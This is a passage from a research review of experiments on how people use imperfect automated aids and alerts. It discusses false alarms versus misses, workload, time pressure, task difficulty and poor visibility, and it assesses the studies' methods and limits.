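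Dixon and colleagues then tested this account more rigorously. The drone studies had exposed each person to only a few errors, and their measures of the other tasks were not very sensitive. In the drifting-ball experiment, students encountered far more errors, and the researchers continuously recorded the ball's distance from its target. They analysed the first few seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. If false alarms affected only compliance, students with the false-alarm-prone aid should have kept the ball on target during those seconds as well as students with the perfect aid did.

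The group whose aid was prone to false alarms had an average tracking error of 243, compared with 182 for the group whose aid was prone to misses and between about 100 and 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the false-alarm and miss groups was not significant. The false-alarm group was also worst at the aided task, detecting failures with a sensitivity (d') of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for the miss group and 3.03 for the unaided group. False alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses had reduced only reliance. Because the two groups did not differ significantly in tracking, the case that false alarms do more harm overall depends mainly on the aided task.

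Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms would make people distrust an aid's silence. Each false alarm interrupts the other task. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so people may conclude that the aid is generally bad without distinguishing between its types of error. Or people may look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster. If they did, it didn't work, because the false-alarm group still took longest to respond.

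A year later, a study of traffic displays seemed to show the reverse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small map for aircraft that would come within three miles. An alert warned of these conflicts and was correct for 75 percent of the 80 aircraft in each run. For the first 12 pilots, the basic version of the alert gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts. For another 12, the researchers lowered its threshold, so it gave 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts.

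The pilots who got more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their sensitivity in detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the first group, and their tracking error was about 11 percent lower. False alarms slowed their responses by about a second, but only when the tracking task was easy or the alert also had a "maybe" level.

| Study | Alerts that were true, false-alarm-prone aid | Events missed by the other aid | Worse for the aided task | Worse for the other task |
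|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 9 of 12 | 3 of 10 | False alarms | Misses, marginally |
| Dixon and colleagues | 40 of 72 | 32 of 40 | False alarms | No significant difference |
| Wickens and Colcombe | 42 of 58 | 10 of 46 | Balanced errors | Balanced errors |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Wickens and Colcombe call their first system "miss-prone", but it made as many false alarms as misses. Pilots did better with a system that made six fewer misses and six more false alarms. The experiment does not show how they would have done with an aid whose errors were nearly all misses.

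Waiting also had different effects in the two tasks. A pilot who responds late to a failed gauge may run out of time. On the traffic map, waiting makes it easier to see whether two aircraft will pass too close, because they keep moving. Wickens and Colcombe think this partly explains the higher sensitivity, though they say the size of the gain remains somewhat unexplained. Some of the gain could be chance, since the two groups were different people and had only 12 in each.

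The share of false alerts may matter too. About 70 percent of the alerts from the low-threshold traffic system were true, compared with 56 percent in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to settings where real events are very rare and well under half the alerts are true. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis, suggests another limit, for highly accurate aids. It found no evidence that false alarms hurt performance more than misses when an aid for screening baggage was right 95 percent of the time.

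To choose an alert threshold for a busy operator, a designer needs to know how many alerts will be false, how long the operator can wait before checking them, and whether waiting will make the judgment easier. A general rule about whether false alarms or misses are worse can't replace this information.

### The 70 percent rule

Researchers often quote a rule of thumb that diagnostic automation, such as an alert that reports whether a system has failed, helps only if it is at least about 70 percent reliable. The rule comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), they took 35 data points from 20 studies and fitted a regression line relating an aid's reliability to the difference between people's performance with and without it. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 0.70, above which people did better with the aid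 on average and below which they did worse.

Reliability explained 41 percent of the variation in the results. Other differences between the studies accounted for the rest, so a particular aid could easily help at 65 percent reliability or hurt at 75 percent. Wickens and Dixon also found that people tended to protect their other tasks when an aid was poor, so most of the harm fell on the task the aid was meant to help with.

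The theory of advice has no threshold at 70 percent accuracy. In the fog example, software that was right only 69 percent of the time still helped an operator who gave it the right weight. If people with other tasks do worse with an aid like that than with none, the reason must be how they use it. They may follow it too readily, lose time to its interruptions, or stop watching for themselves.

These harms depend on load, so the break-even point probably does too. At low load in the drone simulation, the two "60 percent reliable" alerts did not reduce pilots' detection of gauge failures and made pilots faster. The same alerts made detection much worse at high load. A designer who tested one of them only at low load could conclude that the rule was too strict and fail to anticipate the missed failures on a busy mission.

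These studies also define "reliability" differently. Parasuraman and colleagues used the share of malfunctions that the automation detected. Dixon and colleagues used the share of all trials on which the aid was right, including those where it was correctly silent. By that definition, an alert that never sounds is 99 percent reliable if the event it should detect occurs on 1 percent of trials. Wickens and colleagues measured errors relative to the number of failures.

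In a later dissertation meta-analysis, Schuler replaced the single figure with the share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value) and the share of silences that are correct (the negative predictive value). Schuler looked only at experiments in which people did another task at the same time, and asked how often they followed the automation blindly and how often they checked other evidence first.

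People were more likely to act on alerts without checking them (blind compliance) when a larger share of alerts were true (regression coefficient 0.74), and more likely to trust silences without checking (blind reliance) when a larger share of silences were correct (0.89). They checked more as the automation got worse. They seemed to adjust their checking more to errors in its silences (−0.90) than to errors in its alerts (−0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

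Schuler's meta-analysis measured people's behavior, not whether the aid helped them, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 70 percent rule. It does suggest that busy people adjust to an aid's quality by degrees and respond differently to an alert than to the absence of one. An aid with an overall reliability of 70 percent could give mostly false alerts or miss most events, and people would respond differently in each case.

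### Do busy people follow more alerts or fewer?

Experiments that varied the operator's workload had conflicting results on how a heavier load affects compliance. The findings on false alarms and misses do not address that question.

McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2011), in *Understanding the Effect of Workload on Automation Use for Younger and Older Adults*, gave people a 70 percent reliable aid and a second task, at three levels of workload. Younger adults misused the aid more at high workload, complying with it more often even when its alerts were false and complying hurt their performance. Older adults also did worse as workload rose, but they complied with the aid and relied on it at similarly high rates throughout.

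Bliss and Dunn (2000), in *Behavioural implications of alarm mistrust as a function of task workload*, found that people's responses to alarms got worse as their main task became more demanding. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) that help to explain why. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were true, depending on the group.

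When participants had no way to check an alarm, most of them either responded to at least 90 percent of alarms or ignored at least 90 percent. They ignored that many only when half of the alarms or fewer were true. When Manzey and colleagues let participants look up whether an alarm was true, they ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But when the researchers made the other task more demanding, participants went back to ignoring alarms.

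The two sets of results are compatible if load reduces how much operators check alerts. An operator who has no time to check an alert can still accept it or ignore it. Accepting it makes sense if it is usually true and a response takes one keystroke, while ignoring it makes sense if it is usually false or if responding would take the operator away from something more important. Load could then lead to misuse of credible alerts and disuse of those that are often false. No experiment described here has tested this explanation directly by varying load, alert credibility and the demands of responding together.

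A heavier load doesn't always change much. Wickens and Colcombe made their tracking task harder by making the cursor unstable, which nearly doubled the tracking error. Pilots with the balanced-error alert then responded to conflicts more slowly, but their ability to tell conflicts from safe passes did not measurably change. In the low-threshold group, harder tracking reduced this ability only when the alert had a "maybe" level. Pilots could evidently let the cursor drift briefly while they looked at the map, although the researchers had asked them to give tracking slightly higher priority.

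The US Army aviators' higher "compliance" at high workload does not help settle the question, because "compliance" there meant handing over a task rather than accepting an alert.

### Conflicts that the automation misses

A silent failure is a purer test of checking than an alert because it gives the operator nothing to accept or ignore. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) studied such failures in a simulation of air traffic control with 204 students. Participants accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off those leaving it, and watched for pairs that would pass too close to each other. For half the participants, automation resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft higher. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and participants had to decide which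 would conflict. The automation failed on 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups.

Every three minutes, the simulation paused and participants rated their workload from 1 to 10, along with their fatigue, trust and engagement. This let Griffiths and colleagues compare each person with themselves at other times, as well as with other people. When a person's workload rating was one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation then missed. This figure is best read as a change in odds, because it comes from a logistic model. For example, an 80 percent chance of catching the conflict would fall to about 70 percent.

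People who rated their workload higher than others did were no worse overall at catching conflicts the automation missed. These ratings may reflect how someone uses the scale as much as how busy they are, so it is more informative to compare the same person's performance at different workload ratings.

Griffiths and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the effect of workload differed between participants whose automation only highlighted aircraft and those whose automation resolved conflicts. For each extra point of workload, the odds fell by a factor of 2.02 with highlighting and 1.51 with conflict resolution. With highlighting, participants also took nearly 6 seconds longer per point to resolve a missed conflict.

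The researchers did not set the workload in this study, so the association with workload ratings is not necessarily causal. Fatigue rose and fell with workload and had a similar association with missed conflicts. Because the researchers analysed workload and fatigue separately, they could not tell how much of the workload result was due to fatigue. An earlier study by the same group, with 102 people and automation that resolved conflicts, found no effect of workload. Participants in the later study reported higher workload, which may have made an effect easier to detect.

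When people trusted the automation more than usual, they were 1.36 times more likely to catch what it missed, which a simple account of complacency would not predict. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have gone up when people got better at predicting what the automation would do. If so, someone can both trust automation more and check it more effectively. The result also makes it hard to argue that busy participants missed conflicts because they trusted the automation too much.

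In another experiment, with older and younger adults, failures of automation hurt performance only at low workload. This does not necessarily contradict the air-traffic result, because the two studies measured different things. This experiment compared performance on trials where the automation worked with performance on trials where it failed. High workload may reduce performance on both, which would shrink the difference between them even if people caught fewer failures. Low workload can also lead people to miss failures, because they may stop paying attention when they have too little to do.

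### What concurrent load changes

Concurrent load affects reliance, in the narrow sense, more consistently than it affects the other components of dependence. People with other tasks check less while the automation is silent, and they catch fewer of the events it misses. Parasuraman and colleagues found this by comparing several tasks with one, and Griffiths and colleagues found it in a within-person comparison. In the drone simulation, the miss-prone alert likewise led pilots to miss many events when they were not free to look at the gauges, but did not reduce their detections when they were. Checking less is sometimes the right response to a busy period, but the people in Parasuraman's experiment whose automation had constant reliability checked less than their load required, since others under the same load checked more with no measurable loss.

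Workload can increase or decrease compliance. It can make people accept false alerts, as it did with the younger adults in the experiment by McBride, Rogers and Fisk, or ignore alarms that may be true, as in the chemical plant. It can also delay a response without changing the person's eventual decision. Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert seem to have kept checking it, but often too late. A count of alerts followed would not distinguish them from pilots who ignored the alert.

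## Do people follow advice more when time is short or the judgment is hard?

Someone with only one task can still run out of time, or face a judgment that would be hard even with unlimited time. Both make the person's own answers worse, which is a good reason to rely more on advice if the advice stays as good as before. In most experiments with short deadlines, people relied on it more. Experiments with hard judgments have conflicting results, partly because the aid's advice also got worse in some of them.

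### Two seconds to compare two faces

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the United States to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 26 pairs for two seconds, 26 for five seconds and 26 for ten. After each pair disappeared, the participant gave a first answer. A simulated facial recognition system then labelled the pair "same" or "different", and the participant gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. Participants knew that the system was right on 92.3 percent of the pairs (72 of 78).

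| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

In Hua and colleagues' study, advice improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points after a two-second view and 12 points after a ten-second view, a significant difference. People also changed their answers significantly more often after the two-second view.

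At least half of that increase came from people having more occasions to change their answers. Hua and colleagues point out that people's first answers were worse after a short view, so they disagreed with the system more often. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that they disagreed with it on about 36 percent of pairs after two seconds and 32 percent after ten. They then switched to the system's answer in about 49 percent of those cases after two seconds and 46 percent after ten, so their willingness to give way may have risen only slightly.

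Participants should have deferred to the system far more often, because the odds that it was right were 12 to 1. If its errors were independent of the person's, someone who gets about two pairs in three right should accept its verdict almost every time, whether they have two seconds or ten. Participants who always accepted it would have scored 92.3 percent. Their extra dependence on the system at two seconds was therefore a small improvement.

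People switched to the system's answer mainly when they were unsure of their own. When the system was right, they switched on 30 percent of trials where their first answer was a guess, and on 6.7 percent where they had said "definitely". But their "definitely" answers were right only 74 percent of the time, much less often than the system's.

### When the face-matching system was wrong

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy at every viewing time, by 44.4, 45.3 and 31.1 percent. These falls are relative to accuracy before the advice, so a fall of 44.4 percent could mean a drop from 45 percent right to 25 percent. People almost never moved away from the system's answer, so these figures are close to the share of right answers that people gave up after wrong advice.

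In the table, people accepted more wrong advice when time was short, but the difference between viewing times was not significant (p = 0.29). The system made only two errors at each viewing time, which gave 258 judgments per condition across all participants. Fewer than half of those began with a right answer that wrong advice could change. With so few usable judgments, chance could have produced the increase, and the test could easily have missed a real one. Hua and colleagues say a task with more system errors is needed to settle the question.

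The experiment does show that people were bad at catching the system's errors even after a ten-second view. This may be because the system tended to be wrong on pairs that people also found hard. The real algorithm behind the simulation had classified all 78 pairs correctly, and the researchers reversed six of its verdicts, choosing pairs that had scored close to its threshold between "same" and "different". The published counts imply that people judged about 45 percent of these pairs correctly before any advice, compared with 67 percent of the rest.

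Hua and colleagues had already run the experiment with an easier set of faces. The results followed the same pattern but were not significant. The researchers attribute this to participants doing so well alone that advice could help them only a little.

Both experiments limited how long participants could see the faces, but not how long they could take to answer. Participants had as much time as they liked to think about the system's verdict, but they couldn't check it because the faces were no longer visible. An operator who still has the picture on the screen but no time to study it is in a different position.

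### Less time to weigh the advice

Other researchers have limited the time for the decision itself. Rice and several co-authors began a series of such experiments with *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from a diagnostic aid, and varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. People with less time to evaluate the recommendations depended on them more, evidently even when the aid was unreliable. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was unreliable.

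With the reliable aid, hurried people did better than unhurried ones. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* recounts that people with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and were less accurate than the aid alone, while people under time pressure tended to comply and matched or exceeded the aid's accuracy. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might be a way to stop people underusing highly reliable automation. That would be risky wherever the aid might become less reliable without warning, because time pressure made performance worse with a poor aid. Tunstall, Rice and colleagues (2014) later qualified the finding in *Time pressure has limited benefits for human-automation performance*.

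In other experiments, hurried people performed worse than their aid. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports two in which participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone, but not of people with the aid. But aided participants had lower sensitivity than the aid would have had by itself, whatever the time pressure. The face-matching participants also performed worse than their system at every viewing time.

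The researchers in the letter-search experiments also found that people examined less of the image when they had less time, and less when they had an aid. One explanation is that each check takes up a larger share of the available time when time is short. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) suggests instead that deciding whether to rely on automation takes mental effort, and people under stress fall back on intuition. Both explanations predict less checking, so the search data are not evidence for one over the other.

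A short deadline can also make people worse at separating good advice from bad. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With 12 seconds to decide instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately, and more transparent advice did not prevent this. Together with the results of Rice and colleagues for unreliable aids, this is better evidence than the face-matching experiment that time pressure makes imperfect advice more dangerous.

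### When the problem and the aid both get worse

Harder judgments could make people depend on an aid more by lowering their self-confidence, or less by exposing the aid's mistakes. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested both predictions in a simulated collision-avoidance task. People depended on the aid less when problems were harder, although the researchers had expected them to depend on it more.

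In their second experiment, 56 psychology students each steered a ship through 40 encounters with another vessel. In 32 of them, an automated adviser called Caskade recommended turning left or right. Students had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn. They then received a score combining safety, efficiency and obedience to navigation rules. An encounter was easy if turning one way would leave much more room between the ships than turning the other way, and hard if the difference was small. The researchers made Caskade err more often in harder encounters, as a real system probably would.

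| Difficulty | Problems | Caskade wrong | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 27% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 41% | 64.3% |

Because difficulty and the aid's error rate rose together, we can't tell from the compliance figures which of them reduced compliance. Students followed about 75 percent of correct recommendations and 57 percent of wrong ones. If those two rates had been the same at every level of difficulty, overall compliance would still have fallen from 75 percent on easy problems to about 68 percent on hard ones, because more of the advice was wrong. That drop, nearly half of the one observed, would require no change in how students felt about the aid or the problem.

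Looking only at correct recommendations removes that part of the fall. On those trials, Pharmer and colleagues found no significant difference in compliance between easy and medium problems, but students followed the advice significantly less often on hard problems than on medium ones. Pharmer and colleagues think students learned from their scores that Caskade was unreliable on hard problems, and trusted it less. They also suggest that students may have been overconfident about solving these problems themselves.

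The result may have a simpler explanation, since even students who never looked at the advice would agree with correct recommendations less often on hard problems than on easy ones. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't rule this out. It also can't confirm the explanation based on trust, because students rated their trust only once, at the end, not separately for easy and hard problems.

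Students may also have had trouble learning from their scores when Caskade's advice was wrong. When it was, students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. Following the wrong advice therefore seems to have been safer, even though the researchers had classed it as worse on safety, efficiency and the navigation rules combined.

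### Hard judgments when the aid stays equally good

Other researchers made judgments harder without making the aid less accurate. People were then more easily misled by it.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments, each with 36 students. The students decided within two seconds whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, and some shapes were close to the boundary between the two. They judged some shapes without help. For the rest, a small avatar above the shape suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82 percent of the time and another 50 percent, no better than chance.

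In the first experiment, students used one aid per session. They were about 8 percentage points more accurate on hard shapes, and 4 points on easy ones, when the aid's suggestion was right than when it was wrong. With the better aid, wrong suggestions also slowed them more on hard shapes, by 77 milliseconds compared with 50 on easy ones. The second experiment mixed trials from the two aids with unaided trials. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions was again larger on hard shapes, and it was not significant on easy ones.

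The first experiment may understate the effect. The researchers excluded four students who scored below 50 percent on hard shapes when the better aid was wrong, because they believed these students were not engaging with the task. But students who relied heavily on a usually accurate aid would also score that low. Excluding them removes some of the strongest evidence of people following wrong advice.

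The researchers describe people as more likely to seek help on difficult tasks, but their experiments measured how strongly advice influenced people, not whether they sought it. On aided trials, the suggestion appeared whether or not the student wanted it.

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) used brain activity to measure how hard each judgment was for the person making it. The 34 participants identified objects in pictures obscured by visual noise, choosing from four options. They had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the picture again with an AI's answer and gave a final answer. The researchers selected the pictures so that the AI was right on 80 percent of them at each of three difficulty levels.

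Participants wore a cap that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Mental effort tends to strengthen slow "theta" waves at the front of the head and weaken faster "alpha" waves further back. The researchers used the ratio between the two to sort each participant's decisions into high and low workload. This sorting matched their earlier labels for 79 percent of the easy and hard pictures. "High workload" here means a hard judgment, since participants had no other task.

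Zhang and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, the odds that people kept a right answer rather than adopting the AI's wrong one were about a tenth as high under high workload as under low workload (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). For example, someone who resisted wrong advice nine times in ten under low workload would resist it a little under half the time under high workload.

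The researchers' method of counting errors probably exaggerates this difference. They counted it as overreliance when someone switched from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer from the AI, but left out cases where someone kept their own wrong answer. People start with more wrong answers on hard pictures, so measured overreliance would rise even if they were no more willing to switch.

This probably doesn't explain the whole result. Someone who guessed at random, and differed from the AI's wrong answer, would still be right one time in three. So if people gave up right and wrong answers equally readily, the counting rule could reduce the odds to about a third of their original level, but the researchers found a reduction to a tenth.

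On hard decisions, participants accepted more wrong advice but not significantly more correct advice. The ideal observer at dusk accepts more of both. These participants seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad without following more of the good advice. People with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone when workload was low, but less accurate than the AI alone when workload was high.

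In half of the sessions, a heatmap showed which parts of the picture had influenced the AI's answer. This explanation had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy at either level of workload. Zhang and colleagues note that a heatmap often highlights a sensible part of the picture even when the AI has misidentified the object, so it does little to help people spot an error. They tested only this kind of explanation.

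Asking people to answer before they see the advice usually reduces overreliance. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that overreliance would be worse in systems that show a recommendation straight away, as many do.

### When people have to switch the aid on

In all of these difficulty experiments, the advice appeared automatically. Patton calls this static automation and contrasts it with discretionary automation, which people can switch on or off. Several studies of static automation had found that people depended on it more as tasks became harder. The few studies of discretionary automation, mostly from the 1990s, had found no effect of difficulty, but one had only ten participants.

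Patton's warehouse experiment also found no effect, in a much larger sample of about 150 students. Students watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to send it off once it was full. At the same time, they matched barcodes made of letters. An aid could signal when the truck was full, and it was right on 13 of 15 trucks. Patton made the barcodes harder to match by using letters of similar shape. Students then chose whether to have the aid for the whole next block. Sixty percent chose it in one condition and 55 percent in the other, a difference that was not significant.

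The aid did not help with the barcodes, which were a separate task. Harder barcodes reduced correctly timed truck departures from 63 to 57 percent, but students' self-confidence did not clearly fall, so they may not have realised that the aid had become more useful. Students who had first done the truck task by hand were also more likely to choose the aid than those who had started with it.

Patton's next experiment varied the difficulty of the task that the aid was meant to help with. Fifty people tried to identify the one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 by moving their own ship and watching how the others responded. They could switch on an aid that highlighted suspicious ships. They used it on 52 percent of problems with 5 ships and 63 percent with 20. That difference was statistically significant, but the overall difference across all four levels was not.

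Over the same range, the aid's accuracy fell from 89 to 62 percent, so people used the aid more as it got worse. This was probably sensible, because even a poor aid could improve on their own performance. They correctly identified the hostile ship and its behaviour only 26 percent of the time without the aid and 43 percent with it. They also had less opportunity than Pharmer's students to blame the aid, because Patton told them after each problem whether their answer was right, but not whether a wrong answer was their own fault or the aid's.

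Use of the aid increased more clearly in a third experiment, with 86 people. Participants switched it on for 45 percent of problems with 2 ships, 78 percent with 15 and 83 percent with 28, although the last two figures did not differ significantly. Their confidence in their own ability fell between 2 and 15 ships, as their use of the aid rose, and both changed little after that.

Patton also tested whether a problem has to be hard, or only seem hard, for people to use the aid more. Before problems with 15 ships, some participants saw problems with 2 ships and others saw 28. The 15-ship problems were meant to seem harder to the first group, but both groups rated them about equally difficult, so the experiment could not answer the question. When Patton analysed all the predictors together, the number of ships and self-confidence each predicted use of the aid, but people's ratings of difficulty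 and workload did not.

In an earlier experiment that Patton describes, Schwark and colleagues told participants that a visual search would be difficult. Participants agreed with the aid more often after hearing this, however hard the search really was. When searches labelled as difficult also carried a higher reward, participants tended to rely more on themselves. Schwark and colleagues did not check whether participants believed the labels, so the effect may not have come from a change in perceived difficulty.

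### Why the results conflict

The difficulty experiments differ in several ways that could affect dependence.

| Study | Aid's accuracy as the task got harder | Feedback | Aid optional? | Change as the task got harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmer and colleagues | Fell from 100% to 59% | Score after each problem | No | Followed fewer recommendations |
| *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* | Constant, 82% or 50% | After each trial | No | Wrong suggestions did more harm |
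| Zhang and colleagues | Constant, 80% | None described | No | Followed more wrong advice, but no more correct advice |
| Patton, warehouse | Constant, about 86% | None described | Yes | No clear change |
| Patton, 5 to 20 ships | Fell from 89% to 62% | Right or wrong, but not whose fault | Yes | Switched the aid on slightly more |

Harder judgments made people more vulnerable to the aid's errors when it appeared automatically and its accuracy held steady. People followed fewer of its recommendations when its accuracy fell and they had a score to learn from. Patton's ship experiment shows that lower accuracy doesn't always discourage people from following an aid, at least when they do very badly alone and can't tell whose mistake caused a wrong answer. These conditions plausibly explain the different results, but the experiments are too few and differ in too many other ways to establish a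 rule.

People can also notice an error without feedback if the right answer is clear to them. An AI that calls a clearly visible dog a boat is obviously wrong, but if the picture is mostly noise, "boat" may seem as likely as anything else. People may therefore accept more wrong advice on hard judgments even though their attitude to the aid has not changed. Such errors may also lower their opinion of the aid less. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which mistakes on ambiguous decisions reduced people's estimates of an AI's accuracy less than mistakes on easy ones. This makes the result from Pharmer and colleagues more surprising, since Caskade made no errors on easy problems.

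Whether the aid is optional also matters, because people may not know in advance when they will need it. In the warehouse, students had to decide whether to use the aid for a whole block before they knew which trucks they would have trouble with. In the ship task, they could see how many ships there were before deciding whether to switch the aid on. People may therefore not use an optional aid when they need it, but an aid that always appears can mislead them on judgments they would otherwise have got right.

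An experimenter has to vary difficulty and the aid's accuracy independently, and include trials without advice, to separate their effects. The shape experiments came closest, with two aids whose accuracy did not depend on difficulty, but they involved split-second judgments with little at stake. Outside the laboratory, an aid will often be less accurate on the same problems that people find hard, and its overall accuracy can hide this. Caskade was right on 75 percent of its recommended turns. A navigator who knew only that figure would give its advice too little weight on easy problems, where it was always right, and too much on hard ones, where it was right only 59 percent of the time.

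## What happens when the operator's own view of a target is poor?

A rushed or busy operator could often judge a target better by looking longer. In darkness or fog, looking longer helps less because much of the information never reaches the eye. An aid with its own sensor can supply some of the missing information, so it makes sense to rely on it more. It is much less certain that a poor view makes people worse at rejecting the aid's errors, because researchers have rarely compared how people respond to wrong advice in good and bad light.

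### Soldiers in dark goggles and night scenes

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) varied the shooter's view and the quality of the advice separately. Twelve soldiers fired live ammunition at pop-up targets. Each scenario had 10 enemy targets and 5 friendly ones, and the two groups wore different camouflage patterns. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light, and the darkest pair made the scene roughly as dim as dusk. Each rifle had a simulated combat identification system, a device that queries a target to help the shooter decide whether to fire. The system was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time, whichever goggles the soldier wore.

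The goggles and the system's reliability both significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers fired on, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed. Soldiers who can't tell friend from enemy might make more of both errors, so a change in friendly fire alone suggests that they tended to shoot when in doubt. However, an experiment with 12 people could easily have failed to detect a change in missed enemies.

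Friendly-fire counts don't show whether soldiers were following wrong advice. With the 60 percent system, soldiers might have shot a friendly target either because the system had misidentified it or because they had stopped believing the system and relied on their own poor view of the target.

*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* separates detecting a target from identifying it as friend or foe. Twenty-eight soldiers looked for human figures in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without an aid that highlighted some of the figures. The aid improved detection more at night than by day. This is good evidence that a detection aid helps more in the dark, but it concerns real targets that soldiers found, not false highlights that they accepted.

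The researchers also made the aid more likely to detect hostile figures than friendly ones, or the reverse, so that a highlight was also a clue to the figure's identity. Soldiers moved their cutoffs in the direction the clue suggested, but not far enough, much as people did when they judged coloured dots with an aid. Justin Hollands, a Canadian defence researcher quoted in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, said that participants who had been told about the aid's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Soldiers detected figures much better with the aid, whichever way it was biased.

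Other experiments kept the view poor throughout. In the US Army study of camouflaged soldiers, participants saw each photograph only briefly, so the study can't show how much the poor view contributed to their errors when the aid was wrong. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) also used a visual detection task, with nearly 275 students, but mainly compared reliance on machines with reliance on other people.

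Distance can also make a target harder to see. Monfort, a former research psychologist with the US Army's night-vision laboratory, studied soldiers using augmented reality, a display that adds markers to the wearer's view. The type of error the system made and the distance to the target strongly affected the soldiers' performance, but had less effect on their ratings of trust and workload. The soldiers may not have realised how much their performance had changed.

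### Targets that the aid does not mark

Marking some targets also changes how people search the rest of the picture. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) had 16 military personnel look for targets camouflaged in terrain while also doing a terrain-recognition task. Cues pointed to some of the targets and were right either 100 or 75 percent of the time.

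*Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were only 75 percent reliable. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), also found that when cues were less reliable, people noticed more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object.

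A more reliable aid can therefore lead people to miss more unmarked targets. But the less reliable cues also helped less with expected targets, so this isn't a reason for designers to make aids worse. How much the extra misses matter depends on whether the scene contains important things that the aid was not designed to find.

The experiment's two levels of image realism are a poor stand-in for good and bad visibility. "Realism" meant how much detail the scene contained, and extra detail might make a target clearer or add clutter that obscures it. People relied more on perfectly reliable cues when the images were more realistic, though Yeh found that realism had no direct influence on trust. The look of an image can therefore change how people use cues, but we can't infer from this result what happens when fog or darkness removes detail.

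### A wrong marker in dim light

Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, studied wrong advice in dim light. Seventeen people wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone flying over countryside. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if an AI had classed it as a target and blue if it had not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". They knew that the AI was not perfect and that the decision was theirs. Half of the 300 trials were set in midday light, and the rest in a simulated night scene with half as much light and a lower sun.

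When the AI was wrong in the night scene, participants were right only 43.5 percent of the time, which Baker and colleagues point out is worse than chance. They describe this as automation bias under high workload.

The "high workload" condition differed only in having a dimmer scene. Participants had no second task and did not steer the drone. Baker and colleagues inferred that the workload was higher because answers were slower and less accurate, but poor visibility alone would have the same effects. A busy operator may do better with fewer tasks, but these participants had only one task and needed more light or a better sensor.

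The experiment also does not show that darkness led people to follow more wrong markers, because Baker and colleagues did not publish the accuracy with wrong markers in midday light. Without that comparison, the 43.5 percent could be due to the dark, the short deadline, the AI's usual accuracy, or objects that were hard to classify in any light.

The paper also does not state how often the AI was wrong, but its averages allow an estimate. In the night scene, participants were right about 92 percent of the time when the AI was right, 43.5 percent when it was wrong, and 84.5 percent overall. These figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 15 percent of trials, or 22 or 23 trials per person. The paper calls these trials "deception", but participants experienced them as occasional mistakes by a fairly accurate aid.

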